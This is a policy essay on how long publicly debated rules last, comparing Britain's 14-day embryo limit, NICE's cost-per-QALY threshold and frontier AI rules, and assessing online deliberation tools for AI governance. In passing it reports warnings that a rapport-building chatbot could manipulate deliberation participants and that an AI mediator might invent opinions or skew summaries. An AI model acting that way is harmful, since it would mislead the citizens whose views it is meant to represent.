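Some publicly debated rules have lasted for decades, though public debate does not seem to be the main reason. Britain has kept a 14-day limit on embryo research since 1990. NICE, the body that judges which treatments are worth their cost to the health service, kept the same spending threshold for roughly 25 years. The main rules for frontier AI are much younger, some are already no longer in force, and the public had little or no part in making them.

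### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived in a laboratory, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended that scientists stop growing any human embryo 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made the limit law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. According to the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), research must stop sooner if the primitive streak, a line of cells that shows where the body's main axis will form, appears first. After the streak appears, an embryo rarely splits into twins.

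Lay people took part mainly through ordinary politics. The committee included lawyers, doctors, a theologian and a developmental biologist, but the government chose its members and nobody convened anything like a citizens' jury. Churches, patients, scientists and politicians then argued about the report for six years. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority at its first main vote in the Commons, and failed only because it ran out of time.

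The 14-day limit is easy to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." She admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. But it was close to a visible change in the embryo, so people who disagreed about an embryo's moral status could still agree on where the line was. The HFEA also licenses each project, and a scientist who breaks the limit commits a crime.

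Until recently, though, the limit barely restricted scientists. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, points out that they could not keep an embryo alive for 14 days until culture techniques improved. Two teams reached 12 or 13 days in 2016. For its first 26 years, then, the law prohibited something nobody could do, so its survival over that period is weak evidence that public debate protected it. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, and more of them want the law changed.

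Scientists relaxed their own guidelines first. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on growing embryos past 14 days and proposed case-by-case review where national law allows it. An article from the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, mentions this change in arguing for a 28-day limit. The HFEA recommended an extension in 2024, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* gives the proposed limit as 28 days. Supporters hope longer studies will help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders.

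Legislators have been slower to change the 14-day limit. The British Parliament substantially revised the 1990 Act in 2008 but kept the limit. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research; previously they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the new law still keeps the 14-day limit.

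Organised public deliberation on the 14-day limit for embryo research came late in Britain. Many participants in a 2023 public dialogue supported some extension, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*. The dialogue also recommended involving more people, so the Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a Citizens' Summit in 2026. The Council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a plan for more than 100 participants to deliberate for 25 hours, in six sessions over about two months. Another 135 people, including many from groups often overlooked in medical research, had already joined separate community conversations.

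The organisers presented three possible approaches to the limit through nine fictional audio scenes, which are still available on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* page. In one scene, a doctor and her niece discuss research into repeated miscarriage.

The project's oversight group noticed a possible bias in how the organisers planned to report the results. The draft outline had one chapter on maintaining the rule and another on changing it. Members asked for the report to include the views of people who wanted a lower limit or none, according to the minutes (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5*, 2026). Organisers who expect an extension could easily overlook people who want a lower limit.

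Scientists can also work outside the limit. They now use stem cells to build models that imitate early embryos, and the Act does not cover these models. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to ban implanting them but opposes regulating them as embryos, an approach that has effectively halted the research in Australia. The 14-day limit could stay in force for another 30 years while applying to less and less of the relevant research.

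### NICE and its Citizens Council

Since 1999, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has advised the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to pay for. It asked a Citizens Council about general values, while committees of experts and patients judged individual treatments.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, so two years at half of full health also count as one. In an invented example, patients on the current treatment live for four years at 0.5 of full health, or 2 QALYs. A new drug gives them five years at 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs, and costs £49,500 more. The extra 1.5 QALYs cost £33,000 each. Under NICE's old range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, a committee would normally have rejected the drug. The range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026, so the drug now falls within it.

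NICE has a threshold because the NHS budget is limited, and spending on an expensive drug may displace care that would have done more good. NICE explains that under the old range, a committee had to consider explicitly whether it could still recommend a medicine that cost more than £20,000 per QALY. Members looked at how uncertain the evidence was and whether the calculation had missed any benefits.

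NICE's Citizens Council first met in 2002. *NICE*, Atkinson and Sheard's history based partly on 65 interviews, describes a group of 30 people who served fixed terms and had no professional stake in healthcare. NICE recruited them through advertisements. It did not let them consider individual drugs, because it did not want them second-guessing its committees. The philosopher Norman Daniels objected that the public was not truly deliberating unless it also dealt with individual questions.

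The Council's first meeting gave his objection some support. NICE asked members what it should take into account when deciding about clinical need. On the second day, the members threw the facilitators out so that they could work out what their task was. A later question, whether a patient's age should matter, was more manageable. The economist Alan Williams told members that reducing inequality in lifetime health meant discriminating against the old, and by his own account convinced only about a third of them. NICE's published values included treating the lives of people of all ages as equally valuable.

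The Council's influence on decisions was modest. Tony Culyer, who sat on NICE's board, recalled that the Council mainly reassured the board that its approach was right, and he doubted that the board had changed much as a result. According to Atkinson and Sheard's chapter *The public and patients*, the Council stopped meeting in 2014 and NICE has since moved to a different programme, NICE Listens. However, NICE lists one more Council report, dated November 2015.

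At least one of the Council's judgements has not lasted. Members advised NICE to let committees use their judgement, rather than a mathematical formula, to take the severity of an illness into account. In 2022 NICE introduced a formula that gives extra weight to QALYs for severe illness.

NICE's spending threshold outlasted the Council, although citizens had not chosen it. NICE had never formally raised it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Because the sum stayed fixed, inflation gradually made the test stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. Drug companies often asked for a higher threshold, while some health economists thought it was already too generous. Cross, Claxton and Hill's *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* cites an estimate that medicines NICE approved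 between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million healthy life years, but that the NHS could have provided five million by spending the money on other care.

On 1 December 2025 the government announced the higher range as part of a trade deal with the United States, which agreed to charge no tariffs on British medicines for three years. Eight days later it opened a five-week consultation on letting ministers set NICE's standard threshold, according to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*. Most responses opposed the idea, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, but the government went ahead.

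The new regulations came into force on 24 March 2026. They also removed NICE's duty to consult on procedural changes that result from a minister's direction (UK government, 2026). A House of Lords committee drew special attention to the regulations (UK Parliament, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026), but the government used a procedure under which regulations take effect unless Parliament votes against them.

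NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year. Cross and colleagues estimate that the whole deal, which covers much more than the threshold, will cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths because money will move away from other care. They assume that the government meets its targets for spending on new medicines without giving the NHS extra money. Ministers have mostly cited a short-term cost of about £1 billion and have not published their own assessment.

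NICE's chief executive defended the change by saying that the government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. That is a good reason for ministers to set the NHS budget, but a weaker one for changing the price of a QALY through a consultation that began after the government had agreed to the change.

The public did contribute to another part of the reform. NICE is adopting new values for different states of health, based on the judgements of thousands of people. Cross and colleagues say that these values will make the same drug appear to produce more QALYs. If so, the test has loosened by more than the change in the threshold shows.

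### Rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, or floating-point operations, and the duties attached to it have applied since August 2025. The European Commission held an open consultation on AI in 2020, which drew more than 1,200 responses, but negotiators did not settle on the threshold until late 2023. Elected politicians approved it, but no citizens' panel considered it.

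President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It required developers training a model above that level to report it to the federal government, along with the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months later and before advances in the technology had made the threshold obsolete.

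California then used the same threshold in SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be more open about safety, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The public could comment on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that influenced the law, but commenting is a more limited form of engagement than deliberation.

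The effect of a computing threshold changes even if nobody amends it. As computing power gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer unusually capable. But more efficient training lets capable models stay below it.

The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were postponed before they took effect. The main group was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed it to December 2027. The same law moved the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. It was also trying to reduce the burden of regulation because it feared that European companies were falling behind.

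Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary, and the public had no part in making or withdrawing it. In September 2023, the company said in a published policy that it would stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge after about 29 months. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had a serious argument that a careful developer who stops alone may let less careful ones take over.

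| Rule | Public's part | How long it stood | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 14-day limit | Six years of open political debate; organised deliberation only recently | Since 1990 | Nothing so far, though technology has created pressure |
| NICE's threshold | Citizens advised on values but did not set the figure | About 25 years | Trade politics, after long pressure from industry |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ | General consultation before the number existed | Since August 2025 | Nothing so far |
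| US order's threshold of 10²⁶ | No organised deliberation | Under 15 months | A new president |
| California's SB 53 | Comments on an expert report | Since January 2026 | Nothing so far |
| EU high-risk duties | General consultation | Postponed before they applied | Politics, competition and late standards |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None | About 29 months | Competition |

These cases cannot show that public debate makes rules last. The 14-day limit had the most debate and has lasted longest, but Parliament also put it in a statute and gave it a regulator, and for most of that time it hardly restricted anyone. NICE's threshold lasted nearly as long, although citizens never chose it. Who can change a rule seems to matter more. A president could revoke the American order alone, and Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, but opponents of the 14-day limit need a majority in Parliament.

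### How can a rule last and still be corrected?

A review date requires someone to reconsider a rule by a set day, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The 14-day limit had no review date, and Britain held its Citizens' Summit on the limit ten years after scientists had come close to reaching it.

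A fixed review date might not have helped, because nobody in 1990 could have known that scientists would get there in 2016. Parliament could instead have required a review as soon as any laboratory kept an embryo alive for ten days. Legislators could set a similar warning level for an AI threshold, low enough for a citizens' panel to finish its work before developers reached the threshold. Because AI capabilities are advancing quickly, the warning level might have to be far below the threshold.

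An expiry clause ends a rule unless somebody renews it, so inaction helps those who dislike the rule. Legislators can reverse this by putting the expiry date on an exemption instead. For example, Parliament could raise the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days for five years, after which it would return to 14 days unless Parliament renewed the extension. To keep the longer limit, scientists would have to show what they had learned from the extra time.

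The AI Act already lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change. This is faster than California's system of recommendations. Such changes could weaken a rule without the public noticing, as NICE's new health values may do. To guard against this, officials could apply each proposed change to, say, their last 50 decisions and publish how many would have come out differently.

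Requiring governments to consult the public again is a more direct way to protect its judgement. French law requires a national debate before the government proposes reforms on bioethics. The 2026 debate lasted six months and included about 120 hearings, some 300 regional events and a citizens' committee, according to Vidal's *Procréation, tests génétiques... L'heure de la synthèse des Etats généraux*. The national ethics committee's summary of about 300 pages described the range of opinion and made no recommendations. It shows legislators where people disagree, but they are free to ignore it.

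For AI, this duty could apply only when a regulator loosens a limit. The regulator could tighten a threshold immediately after an incident and explain the decision later, but would have to wait for a panel's verdict before relaxing one. People who would benefit from a looser limit would then have to wait too. In embryo research, these include couples who keep losing pregnancies for reasons that scientists cannot yet study. The delay is easiest to justify when a mistake would be irreversible, such as allowing a developer to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

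A duty to consult would still not have kept NICE's old threshold in place, because the government did consult and overruled most of the people who replied. A stronger duty would require ministers to publish a reply to the panel's report, and the legislature to then vote in favour of any loosening. Ministers might well have won such a vote, but members of Parliament would have had to approve the higher threshold openly.

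## Can online deliberation keep up with model releases?

Online tools can collect thousands of people's views before the next model takes the lead, but there is little sign that people can also deliberate and get an official answer in that time. The political theorist Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude models in a single week. Recent models have typically held the lead for about seven weeks, so this kind of consultation is already fast enough. But the interviewees did not have to answer each other's arguments or reach a judgement together.

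### How do the methods work?

Organisers have mainly used four online methods, which differ in whether participants learn about the subject and respond to one another:

| Method | What participants do | Deliberation or consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion mapping | Write short statements and vote on other people's | Mostly consultation |
| Video discussion | Read about the subject, question experts and talk in small groups | Deliberation |
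| AI-written group statements | Write an opinion, then criticise and rank drafts that try to reflect the whole group | Limited deliberation, because participants respond to a draft and not directly to each other |
| AI interviews | Answer a chatbot's questions alone | Consultation |

#### Opinion mapping

Governments and researchers in many countries use Polis, an open-source platform, to map opinions. Participants write short statements on a question and vote on other people's statements. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in every group.

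Requiring support in every group can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose Polis sorts 1,000 people into a group of 700 and a group of 300, and a statement needs 60 per cent support in both. A statement supported by 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one fails, despite having 690 votes. A statement supported by 65 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one passes with 665.

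In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, point to a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave.

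The organisers still had a lot to do after the vote. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible, which left 275. The team merged similar statements, kept those with enough support in both groups that Polis found, and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two possible answers. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own.

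The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it was less biased on all nine social dimensions that Anthropic tested, though the company calls the difference small. The two models did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Participants did little of what deliberation normally involves. They cast an average of 34 votes each, so a typical participant considered at most about one in eight of the 275 surviving statements. The groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and Anthropic left out the statements on both sides, whereas a citizens' assembly could have spent an afternoon discussing the disagreement.

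The organisers also avoided having to teach people about AI by accepting only those who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. They added this filter because people in earlier trials had often been confused. The filter made the exercise quicker, but it excluded people whom AI may affect just as much.

#### Video discussion

Video discussion is the closest online equivalent of a citizens' assembly. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs such forums with Meta, as Siu explains in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). The organisers recruit a representative sample in each country and send out briefing materials. Participants then talk in small groups and question experts and policymakers.

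The lab has an AI-assisted platform for deliberating at a larger scale, according to Siu, its associate director. In general, software can do part of a facilitator's job, such as dividing speaking time and prompting people who haven't spoken. Organisers can then run many groups at once without hiring a facilitator for each.

Landemore reports that Meta's 2022 forum brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums considered generative AI. Siu says these involved 1,500 people from six countries in total, while Landemore says each had more than 1,000, so their counts conflict. Participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. They had thought this opinion through, but it is rather general, and neither writer names a Meta decision that it changed.

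Stanford's lab then organised an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which it planned to begin in autumn 2025 with companies including Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Siu hoped it would show companies what users want from agents and help them build trust. A single company would find it harder to steer a forum it shares with others. But companies that sell agents all benefit when people use them, so they may be reluctant to ask which tasks agents should never do.

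The think tank Demos has tested automated moderation in Waves, a €1 million British trial with councils in Camden and South Staffordshire. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first stages in Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care. Demos and its partners then chose 41 of them at random, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions. Trained facilitators led part of the discussion, and participants managed the rest themselves while software nudged those who had not spoken.

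Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants, depending on the session, felt they had opportunities to share their ideas when they managed the discussion themselves. However, some groups sat in silence at first, and several people thought even 10 to 15 minutes was too long. One participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Demos concluded that it was too early to say whether small groups could do without a human facilitator. Groups might find it harder to manage without one when the topic is an unfamiliar AI system rather than social care.

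#### AI-written group statements

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised communication as a way to reach mutual understanding. The system drafts statements that people with different views may all be able to accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, some of whom helped to build it, explain how it works:

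1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.
4. The system combines these predictions like votes in an election and shows participants the leading drafts, which they rank for themselves.
5. Participants criticise the winning statement. The system uses their criticisms to draft new versions, and participants rank those too.

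An invented example shows how the simulated election can find a compromise. Suppose five people are discussing the voting age, and the drafts propose lowering it for all elections, lowering it only for local elections, or leaving it alone. The second model predicts that the first choice of two people would be to lower it for all elections, and that of two others would be to leave it alone. The fifth would choose the local option, which the other four would rank second. The local option wins even though only one person ranks it first, because it beats each alternative by three votes to two in a direct comparison.

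In experiments with groups of up to five people, a full round on one question took about 15 minutes. The system wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, and participants endorsed the system's statements more. Groups were less divided afterwards. However, after participants added their criticisms, the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Some groups might want that protection, but they should know about it before they agree to use the system.

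Participants learn little in the 15 minutes, because the system's designers concentrated on combining opinions rather than improving the information behind them. Participants also see each other's arguments only through the group statement. The process is more than a survey because they have to take other people's views into account, but they can't ask one another to explain those views.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. The three stages would take 45 minutes at 15 minutes each, but the method still needs testing in real conditions. The developers worry that a statement acceptable to a very large group may have little substance, and that people may not notice if the system has invented some of the opinions behind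 it. Publishing each table's statement would at least let participants check the one from their own table.

#### AI interviews

In an AI interview, a chatbot asks an open question and follows up on the answer, and software then summarises the responses. Organisers can learn why people hold a view, which a vote does not show. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, used this method in focus groups. A model proposed policies based on the conversations, and participants voted individually on the proposals.

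Another team's chatbot turned each conversation into a few "value cards", which the participant could then review. The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that reducing a conversation to a few values loses a great deal.

Anthropic interviewed 81,000 people across 159 countries and 70 languages about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. No citizens' assembly could hear from so many people in a week. But everyone interviewed used Claude, so the sample left out people who avoid AI or have no access to it, and their hopes for the technology may be quite different.

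### What have developers done with the answers?

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 each. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners presented their ideas that September, four months after the launch, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

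Many teams found that people's opinions changed frequently, even from day to day. Frequent consultation would reveal these changes, but a developer that responded to all of them would constantly rewrite its rules. OpenAI suggests a process should be thorough enough to find people's more fundamental values, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect meaningful changes.

Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. Faster tools may make these recruitment problems worse, because people already online are usually the quickest to recruit. Speech recognition also worked badly in Tagalog and other Philippine languages, so Rappler's team struggled to transcribe discussions.

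One team, Collective Dialogues, combined quick online methods with slower human ones. Participants read a discussion guide, proposed policies and evaluated each other's ideas. A language model drafted policies from the ideas with the least disagreement, experts refined them, and participants gave reasons for and against them before voting. In the American sessions, every guideline had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, including on vaccine information. An average of 85 per cent supported a clause requiring regular updates as AI's capabilities develop.

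In August 2025, OpenAI reported a larger exercise of its own in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

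This was consultation, because participants worked alone and did not weigh one principle against another. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that participants could judge an erotic answer without considering children's safety. The company adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final wording with participants.

OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec. The public therefore has the least influence over rules that users cannot override, including those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. This is defensible, since someone comparing a few answers at home knows little about catastrophic risks, but that lack of knowledge is a reason to arrange proper deliberation on those rules rather than leave the public out.

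OpenAI produced the sample answers before changing its approach to safety training, so by the time it published the exercise, the answers no longer showed how its latest models behaved. This mattered less than it might have, because participants were judging what a good answer looks like, not whether to release a particular model.

The rules also change quickly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually describes behaviour it expects from its models within the next three months. If a citizens' panel spent three months on one version, the models that version described would probably be in use by the time the panel reported. OpenAI accepts public feedback on the Model Spec, but its staff approve the final changes.

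Anthropic's experiment did not lead to a regular role for the public. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, who advised on OpenAI's grants, also says they never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support.

### Which stages have become faster?

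Governments' ordinary consultations suggest that collecting opinions faster would save only part of the time. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how three countries asked for written comments on AI:

| Country | Time open for comments | Submissions | Wait for an official document after closing | Evidence that comments mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 days | 326 | More than three months | The report did not show how they influenced it |
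| Colombia | 8 days | 73 | 6 days | The final plan kept the draft's structure and content |
| Australia | 64 days | 510 | 166 days | The government gave a detailed reply and set up a temporary expert group |

Even if Australia had collected every submission on the first day, people might still have waited 166 days for the reply. The process would have been 28 per cent shorter, but the leading model would still have changed about three times during the wait.

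AI could also help officials read the submissions, but reading was probably not the main cause of delay. One official reading 20 a day could finish all 510 in 26 working days. Deciding how to respond and getting other departments to agree probably took longer.

Colombia took only two weeks from the first day of comments to the final plan. But the ministry had released the draft just two days before it invited comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but six days was very little time to consider a serious objection. The final plan also did not show which changes came from the comments.

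Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response to the comments. Their work suggests that a faster tool would make little difference to a government unwilling to act on the answers. It does not show that online deliberation would fail, because they studied only three countries and an old-fashioned method.

Recruiting a representative group also remains slow. A company can invite its own users almost immediately, but a council has to find people who would not normally take part. The Waves trial in Camden partly solved this by inviting a large number of residents to answer one question and then choosing a small group from those who replied. Only about 3 per cent of respondents went on to deliberate.

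The learning stage is the easiest to shorten, but organisers usually do so by leaving things out. Anthropic selected people who already knew about AI, and OpenAI showed participants examples instead of asking them to study its rules. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could give each participant an "expert on tap" to answer questions using material organisers had already checked. This could save time and help people who are reluctant to ask questions in front of others. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that builds rapport with participants could manipulate them.

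Some questions take a long time to settle because they are hard. Tessler and colleagues mention the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of consultation to reform. A machine could have drafted compromises in seconds, but patients, doctors and officials would still have had to decide how much a patient's age should lower their priority for a kidney.

### What can AI not do in a democracy?

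Using language models to summarise what people say saves time, but errors can easily go unnoticed. Lazar and Manuali cite research in which models summarised comments to an American government agency and introduced small but significant changes of meaning. Other studies found that models have political biases, and that they report common points well but often miss unusual ones. If 990 people welcome a new benefits system and ten explain that it would cut off their disability payments, a summary that reports general approval leaves out the most important information.

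Most of these studies are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but bias remains a problem. Landemore describes an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. Organisers could reduce the risk by letting participants correct summaries of their views and by having people check a random sample of the rest.

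Lazar and Manuali's main objection is about making decisions, and a more accurate model would not answer it. People who lose an ordinary vote can see how the count produced the result, which gives them a reason to accept it. If a language model writes the group's conclusion, they cannot inspect the model's reasoning in the same way. They may also suspect that the model is biased or that somebody has manipulated it.

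The Habermas Machine avoids part of this objection because it combines rankings by a known rule and participants vote on the leading drafts themselves. However, a model's predictions of their preferences determine which drafts they see. If those predictions are less accurate for some people, perhaps because they do not write in standard English, those people will have worse drafts to choose from.

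Lazar and Manuali also object to using AI to stand in for citizens. A model might predict how someone would vote, but that person would not develop civic skills or have the chance to change their mind after meeting an opponent. They suspect that people are more willing to compromise face to face, and they think people's unwillingness to spend so much time deliberating is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of facilitators.

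They see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots, and think the models could also help citizens find and understand political information. OpenAI's survey on how a chatbot should answer sensitive questions seems acceptable by this standard, but it would not be acceptable for a government to let a model decide whether a developer could publish dangerous weights.

A further problem is that the companies control their own consultations. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey, used its own model to interpret its own rules, and decided which changes to accept. Anthropic says it might not have been able to train the public's model without close help from the people who had developed its training method. Outsiders can check some of the work because both companies published data from their exercises, but they cannot make either company ask whether it should be building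 more powerful models at all.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore shares some of these concerns but thinks the companies' reach is too useful to ignore, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. That August, she proposed using chatbots to begin work on a global constitution for AI. Her plan has three tiers, each slower and deeper than the last:

1. Chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. This could produce a draft within months, with separate results for each region.
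2. People would discuss and revise the draft together online, in real time, with AI facilitators.
3. Every country and region would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite when criticising abuses.

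She recommends starting with chatbots because she thinks no other format is fast enough. But she expects even the chatbot stage to take months, during which the leading model would probably change more than once. That matters little for questions about lasting principles. The main advantage of a chatbot consultation over an assembly is that it can reach many more people.

Landemore also overstates the results of Anthropic's constitution experiment when she says it showed that this kind of consultation works, can scale, and can make a model better. The improvement was a small reduction in bias. The participants were about 1,000 Americans who already knew something about AI, so the experiment does not show whether most of the world would accept the same constitution.

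She admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, and that people may struggle to see how a model turned their answers into a draft. She suggests having several models debate the text to create a record of their disagreements, although a few companies would still control all the models. She points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that people later corrected this. But the correction often took generations, so the precedent offers little reassurance to people the chatbots leave out.

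Another danger is that the process will stop after the chatbots have finished. Companies could train models on the draft and describe it as the public's view, while governments decline to pay for the assemblies. Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the early draft becomes fixed, but those tiers need public money and official backing that the companies cannot supply. The organisers could set the draft to expire after, say, two years unless people have deliberated on it by then.

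## Would a permanent citizens' body solve the timing problem?

A permanent citizens' body would solve part of the timing problem. It can start work without recruiting members or waiting for a minister to commission it, and it can return to a technology as people learn more about it. But its members still have to study each new question, and a government can take as long to respond to a permanent body as to a one-off panel.

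East Belgium, Paris and Brussels all have a permanent body with rotating members, though nobody designed these bodies for AI.

### What permanence saves

Suppose, as before, that a one-off panel's verdict takes effect 40 weeks after recruitment begins. The table uses invented figures to divide those weeks between the stages and to show how many weeks a permanent body would need.

| Stage | One-off panel | Permanent body | Permanent body with a deadline for the reply |
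|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting members | 8 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Introducing them to AI | 3 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Studying the question | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Discussion | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Official response | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Putting it into effect | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total | 40 weeks | 29 weeks | 21 weeks |

Making the body permanent saves 11 weeks, and the deadline saves another eight. A recent model stays in a public chatbot for about 24 weeks, and a verdict can take effect within that time only with both savings. Even then, the developer would withdraw the model three weeks later. A government could set the same deadline for a one-off panel, which would then take 32 weeks.

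Permanent staff account for some of the saving. In newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), the original proposal for East Belgium, a permanent secretariat draws the lots, prepares the information and invites the experts. A government could keep an office like this and still choose new members for every question.

Eleven weeks makes hardly any difference to a rule that lasts eight years. A permanent body's ability to return to the subject matters more. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), an assembly in East Belgium proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The later group could draw on more experience of phones in classrooms, and nobody had to know in 2022 whether a partial ban would be enough.

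### Three bodies already at work

| | East Belgium | Paris | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Permanent council of 24; assemblies of 25 to 50 | 100 | 65 to 100 |
| Term | 18 months on the council; one topic for an assembly | About a year | One cycle |
| Rotation | A third of the council every six months | Everyone at once | A new group for each cycle |
| Agenda | The council chooses, but at least one topic must come from Parliament | Members choose some topics and the city executive refers others | One theme for each cycle |
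| Record | 7 of 14 recommendations on care had an effect | City council adopted the first two groups' formal proposals; progress on them varies | Fourth cycle due to report in February 2027 |

#### East Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has about 77,000 residents and its own parliament, which makes laws on subjects such as health and education. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to create a permanent Citizens' Council and a series of temporary assemblies. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) explains that the Council chooses a topic and convenes an assembly of randomly selected residents, who write the recommendations. Council members are drawn by lot from former assembly members. A third of them are replaced every six months, so newcomers join colleagues who have already served for six or twelve months.

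A parliamentary committee discusses the recommendations with the assembly in public. It can reject them, but it has to reply to the report and justify any rejection. The two groups meet again to discuss the reply, and once more a year later to see what has happened.

A permanent council has not always made the process fast. The first Council took about ten weeks to choose its topic in 2019. For a later assembly, the Council asked for suggestions in May 2022 and chose the integration of immigrants in January 2023, according to *You can never do enough for integration*. Even then, it considered the topic too broad and left the assembly to narrow it down.

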